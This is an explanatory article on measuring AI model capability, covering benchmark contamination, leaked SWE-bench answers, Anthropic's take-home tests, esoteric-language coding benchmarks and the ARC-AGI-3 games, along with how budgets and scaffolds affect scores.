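Evaluators can compare models by plotting score against budget. For example, in *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro used software that keeps a collection of programs, has a model rewrite promising ones and tests the results. With Gemini 3 Pro, the best program took 12,865 cycles after 15 minutes, 2,637 after 29 and 2,160 after 35. The next 100 minutes saved only 4 more cycles. Gemini's best program would therefore have taken about six times as many cycles under a 20-minute limit as under a 40-minute one, while doubling the limit from one hour to two would have made almost no difference. The first 15 rounds cost about $3 and all 45 cost $9.

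In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no progress in 20 rounds, yet the same model reached 1,548 cycles with Anthropic's harness. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model can't improve further or just that the scaffold doesn't suit it.

Plotting performance against hours favours a model that runs many attempts in parallel. A count of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, includes all of that work. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5. But a token from one model can cost much more than a token from another. Money is the only one of these units that accounts for both wages and parallel agents, but the figures change whenever a provider changes its prices. Some developers now report at least one point on the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the model at roughly 40 minutes per task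 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding people to the plot takes a lot of expert time. RE-Bench's 71 attempts took up to 568 hours of expert work and covered only seven problems.

Setting separate budgets for people and models costs less. METR asks people to finish as fast as they can. It gives agents six trials per task with a token and time limit, then checks whether the tokens were enough. However, the comparison depends on the budgets the evaluator picked. Separate budgets work for ranking models but not for take-home tests, because an employer can't cap how many tokens an applicant uses at home. Sending out the documentation a day early would give people time to read it, but an applicant could give it to an agent the same day.

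The remaining option is to set longer tasks. These appeal for hiring because, Hume says, the work left to Anthropic's performance engineers is mostly tough debugging, system design and checking that systems are correct, which are skills that are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. But longer tasks mostly take up candidates' time. Hume originally chose four hours partly because candidates wanted room to recover if a bug held them up, and at that length the roughly 1,000 people who took the test spent about 4,000 hours on it in total. A test as long as the tasks that GPT-6 Astra can finish would take each of them a work week, or about 40,000 hours in total, and the model might still pass if the work were of a kind that a program can check.

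## Common domain knowledge and leaked answers

Hume first tried to replace the beaten take-home with a new problem, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved it. The problem came from one of the trickier optimizations in Hume's own work, transposing a table of numbers on a chip (turning its rows into columns) without memory conflicts.

### The transposition problem

Fast memory on a chip often consists of several banks, each of which can deliver one number per clock cycle. Suppose a chip has four banks and keeps column A of a table in bank 1, column B in bank 2, and so on. It can read a whole row in one cycle, because the four numbers come from different banks. Reading a whole column takes four cycles, because all the numbers come from the same bank. This is a bank conflict. Engineers commonly avoid it by shifting each row one bank further along than the row above:

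| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 |
| Row 2 | D2 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
| Row 3 | C3 | D3 | A3 | B3 |
| Row 4 | B4 | C4 | D4 | A4 |

Every row and every column now uses each bank once, so the chip can read any row or column in one cycle. Hume's real problem was harder and involved the two-dimensional registers of a TPU.

Hume simplified the problem for a simulated machine and had Claude write the code in under a day. Opus 4.5 then rewrote the whole program so that the data didn't need transposing, a shortcut Hume hadn't thought of. For example, a program that turns columns into rows only to add up each one can instead add the original rows to each other, which gives the same totals.

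The shortcut wouldn't have worked in Hume's real case, so the simplified version had lost a constraint that made the original hard. Hume changed the problem to rule out the shortcut. Claude then made progress but didn't find the most efficient solution, so the problem looked usable. Hume tried again with "ultrathink", a Claude Code feature that gives the model a longer thinking budget, and Claude solved it, using the tricks for fixing bank conflicts. If Hume had tested only the default setting, applicants would have received a problem they could solve by turning on ultrathink.

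### Knowledge or reasoning?

Hume's explanation is that Claude could draw on other engineers' experience with the same problem. This is plausible, but the episode doesn't establish it. The shortcut was new to an expert on the problem, which looks more like reasoning than recall. The longer thinking budget is ambiguous evidence, since a model could use it to reason or to try more remembered tricks.

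In 2023, Hume based a live interview question on a niche problem from work that needed more problem-solving than knowledge, because the team's other questions used common tasks that early Claude models knew well. The obscure subject helped for a while, but models got better at such problems too, and two Claude models later solved the question between them.

A better experiment would pair problems that are equally hard for people who know neither subject, one from a much-discussed area and one from an area few people have written about. If the model did much better on the familiar one, prior knowledge would be the likely reason. The evaluator could then explain the trick needed for the unfamiliar problem and see whether the difference disappeared.

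Another way to separate the two is to change a familiar problem so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) did this with elementary-school problems in Chinese and found that subtle changes could cut the performance of the leading models of the time by more than half. Adding instructions or examples didn't fix the problem. But a model may assume a changed condition is a typo, which is often the right assumption with a real user's question.

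An employer can't use the transposition problem, whether the model is reasoning well or relying on what engineers have written. The difference matters for choosing the next problem, because an obscure subject helps much less if the model is reasoning well.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is a different problem, in which the training data contains the evaluation's actual problems or answers. Claude can't have seen Hume's new problem in training, but SWE-bench Verified consists of old bugs from public projects, and the fixes are public too.

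OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information comes from the release notes, and an experienced Django developer might remember it too. The case lies between a leaked answer and ordinary domain knowledge, but the pass is still weak evidence that GPT-5.2 could have worked out the change from the description.

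OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, original human fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

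In OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task description and produced the fix, including its exact condition for a missing username or password. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

These are selected examples, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce. They show that some answers leaked into training, but a model that reveals a fix under persistent questioning may not use it in an ordinary trial.

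In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how common leaks are. They showed each task's description to a model bit by bit, without the code, while human experts checked the model's answers for details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model they tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled concrete parts of the fix or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure seems to include tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from knowing the project.

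Memorized answers especially help when a task description omits something the tests require. OpenAI counted at least 82 of the 500 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible because of flaws. Yet archived results from Vals AI, which runs model benchmarks, imply that Claude Opus 5 failed only about 16 tasks. Even if all 16 were among the 82, it passed about 66 of the flawed tasks. Contamination could explain much of this, although a model can also guess some missing details from a project's conventions.

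OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### A comparison with newer bugs

A model that names the right file without seeing any code may simply know how a project organizes its files. Comparing old tasks with newer bugs from the same project helps to separate this from memory of particular tasks. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the project's name and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate on SWE-bench Verified:

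| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports that don't mention file paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

If o3 had relied only on knowing the projects, it should have done about as well on the newer reports. But people had selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could also make the right file easier to name. Liang and colleagues compared report lengths and project sizes for some of their task sets, but not for the newer reports.

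Clearer bug reports don't as easily explain the results of their test of exact wording. They deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the human version, compared with 18.2% on newer bugs from the same projects. A clearer bug report might help a model write a correct function, but is less likely to lead the model to the same wording.

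### The contamination gap

The contamination gap is a model's score on public tasks minus its score on matched fresh tasks:

gap = public score − fresh score

Fresh tasks are ones the model can't have seen in training. They match the public tasks if both sets are equally hard for a model that has memorized none of them. If a model passes 80% of the public tasks and 60% of the matched fresh ones, the gap is 20 percentage points.

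Without good matching, a difference in difficulty can look like contamination. Suppose a model has seen none of the tasks, and passes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones:

| Set | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% |
| Fresh | 40 | 60 | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% |

The scores again differ by 20 points, although the model remembers nothing. The difference disappears if the evaluator compares tasks of similar difficulty. The evaluator can measure difficulty by how long people need for each task, but not by how often the model passes it, because remembered answers would make hard public tasks look easy.

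Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini passed 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of 110 newer tasks, a difference of 29.5 points. When they disguised the Verified tasks by changing names, layout and code, the model still passed 35.6%. About 11 points of the difference therefore seem to depend on familiar details. The other 18 could arise because the newer tasks are harder, or because the model remembers things the changes don't hide, such as the idea behind a fix.

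Scores can also change a lot between two sets of tasks that are both newer than the model. On SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard that keeps adding new GitHub problems, Kimi K2 Thinking passed 43.8% of the January 2026 tasks and 57.4% of the February ones. The difference may come from easier tasks or from changes in method, since SWE-rebench also removed its 80-step limit and began telling models the names of some functions that the tests call.

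Small task sets add uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6 led SWE-rebench's February ranking with 65.3% on 57 tasks. The listed standard error of 0.66 points reflects only the variation between repeated runs. If the 57 tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 78%, so a contamination gap of a few points would be impossible to detect.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models in October on 100 newly written tasks without public solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Only 26.6% and 23.4% of their trials earned full credit. These scores are far below the best on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference doesn't measure contamination, because ExpertCrowd-SWE selected tasks that current models find difficult.

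In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then compare the two scores, but to interpret the difference they would also need to know how hard the cleaner tasks are.

### Private tasks and date cut-offs

Keeping tasks private is the most direct defence. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further and uses codebases licensed from companies, so even the surrounding code isn't public. The best model, Fable 5.1, passed 38.8% of its trials. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking, and outsiders can't check them. An evaluator who tests a hosted model also has to send the private tasks to the provider's servers and trust the provider not to train on them. Hiring tests are even harder to keep private,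 because every applicant gets a copy.

With a date cut-off, evaluators can use public bugs that are newer than the model. SWE-rebench marks a result in red if it includes tasks from before the model's release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes another benchmark that keeps adding recent bugs. New tasks also help when developers have tuned their scaffolds to old ones. *SWE-rebench* (2025) points out that developers often do this with parts of SWE-bench, which can raise scores there even if the model has never seen the tasks.

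The drawback of a date cut-off is that every new model needs newer tasks. To compare models from different years, evaluators must either use old tasks that the later model may have seen or compare scores on different tasks. The cut-off also doesn't stop an agent from looking up a recent fix during the trial. SWE-rebench therefore turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing network access and the later git history.

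Evaluators who have to use older bugs can look for signs of copying. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 passing solutions with the original fixes and found that 44 shared no changed lines with them. The paper also examined the agent's work for the 53 most similar solutions and found no strong evidence of memorization overall, but couldn't rule it out. Similarity is a weak test of copying, because two engineers can independently write the same short fix, and a model can remember the idea behind a fix but write it differently.

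### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's publisher puts in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every file that contains it. OpenAI recommends removing these files strictly and protecting published test data with passwords.

The filter fails if a developer doesn't apply it or if someone copies a task without the marker. It also can't remove a bug fix that was on GitHub long before anyone put it in a benchmark. If a model can recite the marker, that suggests it trained on a marked file, but a model that can't recite it may still have seen the answers.

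A statistical test can detect some leaks without any marker. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the order in which a benchmark lists its problems. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign it no higher a probability than a random order. Such a model would rank the published order above all of 99 random orders only 1 time in 100. The test found little evidence of pervasive contamination in four public models. It isn't well suited to SWE-bench, because a model can learn the fixes from the original projects without training on the benchmark's list.

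### Altered versions of known problems

Evaluators can also disguise tasks that may have leaked. Chen and colleagues reworded bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered code within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Together, these changes lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the reports made almost no difference.

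A lower score after renaming doesn't necessarily indicate contamination, because names also help people who have never seen the code. An engineer would take longer to find a login bug if `login.py` had an unrelated name. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found that changing the displayed file paths reduced a small model's accuracy at finding the buggy file from about 62% to 42%.

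Chen and colleagues also applied their changes to the 110 newer tasks to check whether the changes just made tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini passed 17.27% of these tasks both with and without the changes, although it used 22% more input tokens with them. This supports their view that the drop on Verified comes from lost familiarity. But 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and a drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide.

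Sometimes a model can solve a task without familiar names but needs more actions to do it. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with disguised ones, but reached the same fix both times. Under a limit of 100 actions, it would have failed the disguised version despite being able to solve it.

### Newly written tasks

Writing new tasks keeps the answers out of existing training data without limiting the evaluator to recent bugs. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, engineers proposed changes to real projects they knew well. They couldn't use a bug someone had already fixed in public, and they had to come up with the idea and the reference solution without AI. Vrdoljak and colleagues then compared the tasks with about 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. They published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

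This takes a lot of expert work. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. Vrdoljak and colleagues also acknowledge that models have probably trained on much of the surrounding code, because the projects are public, and that the 24 published tasks will eventually enter training data too.

New tasks can still have familiar solutions, as Hume's transposition problem did.

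## Tasks unlike the training data

Claude Opus 4.5 may have solved the transposition problem by drawing on what other engineers had written. For the next version of the take-home, Hume wanted a problem on which a person's reasoning could beat the model's larger store of experience, so it had to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Tests for ranking models have used the same idea, with rare programming languages and with games that come without instructions. The best scores on both kinds of test rose from near zero to near perfect within months.

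### Judging novelty from the outside

In statistics, a test is out-of-distribution if its examples come from a different probability distribution than the training examples. Outsiders can't apply this definition to a commercial model, because developers don't publish their training data. Failure doesn't show that a task is out-of-distribution either, since a model can fail a task that is familiar but hard. Designers therefore have to rely on public signs that a task is unlike the training data.

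The simplest sign that a task is unlike the training data is that little public code resembles it. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) chose five esoteric programming languages, which hardly anyone uses for real work, and compared how many GitHub repositories were tagged with each language's name. Python had 684,596, while Brainfuck had 2,028 and Shakespeare had 11. They also argue that developers have little reason to train models on these languages, because no customer needs software written in them. That argument weakens once a benchmark is so well known that a high score has commercial value.

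Designers can also search public code for overlap with their tasks. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, did this for four of the five languages and found far less public code than for mainstream ones. They claim only that the languages have little code and few tools around them. They can't see what the models trained on, so they don't formally claim that the languages are out-of-distribution.

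The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI reasoning benchmarks, used program length to check whether its new games were too similar to each other. Under the rule described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose each game takes a 300-line program. If a single 280-line program solves both, the games share most of their logic. If the shortest joint program has 550 lines, they share little. The rule compares the new games only with each other, so the designers relied on their own judgement to keep them unlike older video games.

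A task can also be new in one respect and familiar in another. Sorting a list in Brainfuck is a textbook problem in a rare programming language, while in a game without instructions the player has to work out even the goal. Which part is new matters a lot once an agent has tools.

### Hume's puzzle test

Hume took the idea for the new take-home from Zachtronics, whose programming games give players odd and very limited instruction sets. In Shenzhen I/O, a program runs across several chips that send each other messages, and each chip holds only about ten instructions and has one or two registers (slots for a number). Players who run out of registers have to store information in strange places. For example, a chip that must keep track of whether a light is on could have two copies of the same loop, one for when the light is on and one for when it is off, so that its position in the program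 records the light's state.

The new test consists of puzzles that use a tiny instruction set. The score is the number of instructions in the solution, and lower is better. Hume first wrote one medium-hard puzzle and gave it to Opus 4.5, which failed. Hume then wrote more, and colleagues who had spent less time on the puzzles checked that they could still beat Claude.

The original take-home came with a viewer that showed every instruction the simulated chip executed. The new one has no debugging tools, only starter code that checks whether a solution is valid. Candidates can add print statements or have a model build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. The test measures, among other things, how much effort they put into tools.

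Hume regrets losing the realism and varied depth of the original. The argument for the puzzles is that they simulate novel work, where an engineer can't fall back on a known solution. They may also leave less to luck, because a candidate who gets stuck on one puzzle can still do well on the others. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far. Hume gives no figures for the correlation, and the quality of past work is only a proxy for how well someone would do at Anthropic.

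When Hume described the puzzles in January 2026, it was unclear how long they would remain hard for AI models. Later published results, such as Claude Fable 5's 999 cycles, are for the original take-home rather than the puzzles. The evidence that the puzzles resist AI therefore covers only Opus 4.5, and models have since become much better at other unfamiliar tasks.

### Easy problems in rare languages

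EsoLang-Bench contains 80 programming problems in four difficulty levels of 20 each. The easiest involve tasks like adding two numbers, and the hardest require classic algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program must produce exactly the right output on all six.

The five languages are strange in different ways:

- A Brainfuck program moves along a row of memory cells and has only eight commands.
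- A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of characters, and execution can turn left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda programs combine a few basic functions, without ordinary variables.
- A Shakespeare program looks like a play, in which characters do arithmetic by complimenting and insulting each other.

All five languages are Turing-complete, so any algorithm that works in Python can in principle work in them too. Sharma and Chopra could therefore use the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript as a control. Top models solved all of them in those two languages.

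For problems in the rare languages, Sharma and Chopra gave the five models they tested the language's documentation but not the tests. In some conditions, the models also saw three solved examples or could revise their program up to five times after seeing what the interpreter returned when it ran the program. The best result was from GPT-5.4, which solved 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with interpreter feedback. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of these languages. The solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

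The failures also differed between languages. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs often ran but computed the wrong thing, for example because a pointer was one cell off. Every Whitespace program from every model was invalid. Models kept adding visible characters, such as the marks that set off a block of code, even when the prompt forbade them.

### The same languages with files and a shell

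A second study by Sharma and colleagues, published in June 2026, tested agents instead of single answers. It used the same problems but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session, in a fixed order and without going back. It could edit files, use a shell and run its programs locally as often as it liked. It had three submissions per problem, and after each one it saw how many of the six hidden tests had passed, but not the tests themselves.

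This table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved in its first session, along with the SWE-bench Verified scores that Sharma and colleagues collected from public reports:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
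| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

GPT-5.4 failed only one of 320 problems. The tests were hidden from the agents during the session, but Sharma and Chopra had already published them online. Copying probably doesn't explain most of the passes, though, because the instructions prohibited reading private test files and the logs show the strongest agents building and debugging their own solutions.

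### How the agents wrote Brainfuck

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that print Brainfuck instead of writing Brainfuck themselves, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming.

Brainfuck's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` change the current cell by one. The commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero at the start of a pass. If the current cell is cell 1, a program can add its value to cell 0 with `[-<+>]`. Each pass subtracts one from cell 1, moves left, adds one to cell 0 and moves back, and the loop ends when cell 1 is zero.

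Even adding two integers is much harder than this suggests. Numbers arrive as text, so the program has to convert each digit. Adding 1 to a cell that holds 255 resets it to 0, so 200 + 100 comes out as 44 unless the program spreads large numbers over several cells. Negative numbers need separate treatment. The language has no variable names, so the programmer has to remember what every cell contains and which cell the pointer is on. If a value moves to a different cell, every `>` and `<` that leads to it may be wrong.

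A Python program can do this bookkeeping. Here is a very small generator:

```
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) + "<" * (a - b)

def add(src, dst):
    return "[-" + go(src, dst) + "+" + go(dst, src) + "]"
```

The first function prints the moves from cell `a` to cell `b`. In Python, multiplying a string by a negative number gives an empty string, so only one kind of arrow appears. The second function prints a loop that adds one cell to another. `add(1, 0)` gives `[-<+>]`, and `add(1, 5)` gives `[->>>>+<<<<]`. To put the result in a different cell, the agent changes one number and reruns the script.

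Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the problem of adding two integers. It first submitted 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck written directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator with named cells and reusable routines for signs, decimal digits and conditions. The generator printed 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, 13 times as much, which passed all six tests. Agents kept their helper functions for later problems, so the effort of building them was spread over the rest of the session.

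To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade them. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. When they allowed generators but required JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.6 solved 63 and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, the agents solved 55 and 79, respectively. The agents therefore needed a familiar language to write generators in, but it didn't have to be Python.

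The results under the ban probably overstate the effect of the generators themselves, because the ban also took away the agents' shell. Without a shell, an agent can't use a script to test a program on fifty different inputs, which would help even someone who writes every Brainfuck symbol by hand.

### Advice against working code

Weaker agents might fail because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't build one that works. Sharma and colleagues tested both explanations by giving three of these agents two kinds of help. The first was written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test locally. The second added a small library of working helper code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions. The library could assign cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, but contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

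| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference. With the library of prebuilt basic parts, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus 4.6 had without help, so it could evidently write the programs once it had those parts. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the library. Opus 4.6 also improved as the limit on local runs rose from three per problem to no limit, but the extra runs didn't help the weakest agents, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero.

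These results also show how the benchmark could lose its value even if the answers never leak. If somebody publishes a good Brainfuck library and models learn or download it, Sonnet 4.6's score could rise from 15% to 80% without the model getting any better at building such tools.

### What a wide spread is worth

The best and worst of the six agents are 88.4 points apart on the rare languages, 43.5 on LiveCodeBench (a set of programming-contest problems), 33.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified. A wide spread is useful for ranking models because random variation is less likely to reverse the order.

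But a test can separate models' scores by measuring something narrow. On Brainfuck, much of an agent's score depends on whether it builds one set of helper functions. The 80 problems therefore aren't independent trials, since a good helper from problem 10 makes problem 11 easier. The published confidence intervals assume independence, so they are probably too narrow. Sharma and colleagues repeated each session twice and found that differences between the runs were small compared with the gaps between agents, which is better evidence that the ranking is real.

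Some of the spread also comes from the settings, since GPT-5.4 ran at extra-high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 mini at medium. Leaked answers may partly explain the narrow range on SWE-bench Verified, because they can raise weaker models' scores. Kimi K2.5 scored higher there than Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but came last on the rare languages. It may adapt poorly, it may have memorized more of SWE-bench, or its scaffold may have suited the new test less well.

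At the top, the spread had already run out. A benchmark on which GPT-5.4 scores 99.7% can't show that any later model is better.

### Games without instructions

EsoLang-Bench presents familiar problems in a rare notation. ARC-AGI-3 also removes the problem statement. It has 135 turn-based games, played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo action, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

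A player might press a key, see a shape rotate, and guess that the aim is to fit it into a gap. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine several mechanics that the player has learned. The games use no words, numbers or symbols with a cultural meaning, such as green for "go". They require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose.

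ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games unlike the public ones because models seemed to have overfitted to its earlier puzzles.

The score compares the number of actions that an agent takes with a human baseline. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent gets

level score = (h / a)²

up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes before each move.

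In March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. These scores are low mainly because the agents left most levels unfinished, not because of the squared formula. ARC Prize stops an agent that has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline, so any level it finishes earns at least about (1/5)², or 4%. An agent that finished every level just before the cutoff would score around 4%.

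ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the logs of two later models to find out why models fail. In the most common failure, a model correctly identified the effect of an action, such as an object rotating, but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it the first time they played. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

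### How much the agent remembers

Some of the failure came from the way ARC Prize ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. This left the model with its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the set-up deleted the oldest part too.

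OpenAI reran the public games, letting the model keep its reasoning between actions and summarize a long history instead of losing the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. These settings contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

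Other scaffolds contain information about the games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games and then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. In another, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The improvement seems to depend on how well the researchers' strategies fit the game, so the 97.1% is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

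ARC Prize now publishes results for both a standard set-up and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and summarizes long histories. According to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter in September. The adapter score was still 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". Each game in the 99.9% run cost about $340, compared with about $13 for one attempt by a human tester.

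In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, but it reached that score only with the adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The set-up explains only part of the rise since March. On the standard set-up alone, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Comparing scores across the two set-ups exaggerates the progress. One widely repeated comparison of this kind puts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web traces it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage had used it.

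ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the best models from each other when they can use their memory. It still separates weaker models. In ARC Prize's table, Grok 4.7 scores 10.05% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.81%.

### Do low scores show missing reasoning?

The subtitle of EsoLang-Bench describes it as an evaluation of "genuine reasoning". The implied argument is that a model that solves a problem in Python knows the algorithm and, if it can reason, would use the documentation to implement that algorithm in a new language. By this argument, a model that fails to do so must have succeeded in Python through familiarity.

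Critics can object that these languages are hard for anyone. Their inventors made them awkward on purpose, and Sharma and Chopra count this as one of the reasons that models fail. The Python control rules out that the problems are too difficult or the tests broken. It doesn't rule out that Brainfuck is simply a much worse language to write in, because Python and Brainfuck differ in two ways at once:

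| | Convenient language | Awkward language |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to models | Python | Assembly code for a common processor |
| Unfamiliar to models | A new language with variables and functions | Brainfuck |

EsoLang-Bench compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. Measuring the effect of familiarity alone would require a comparison within one column. Sharma and Chopra mention an earlier study that comes closer by using rare languages derived from Python. In one of these, Pyth, solved examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, whereas examples hardly helped in EsoLang-Bench. A model can apparently learn a rare language faster when it resembles a familiar one.

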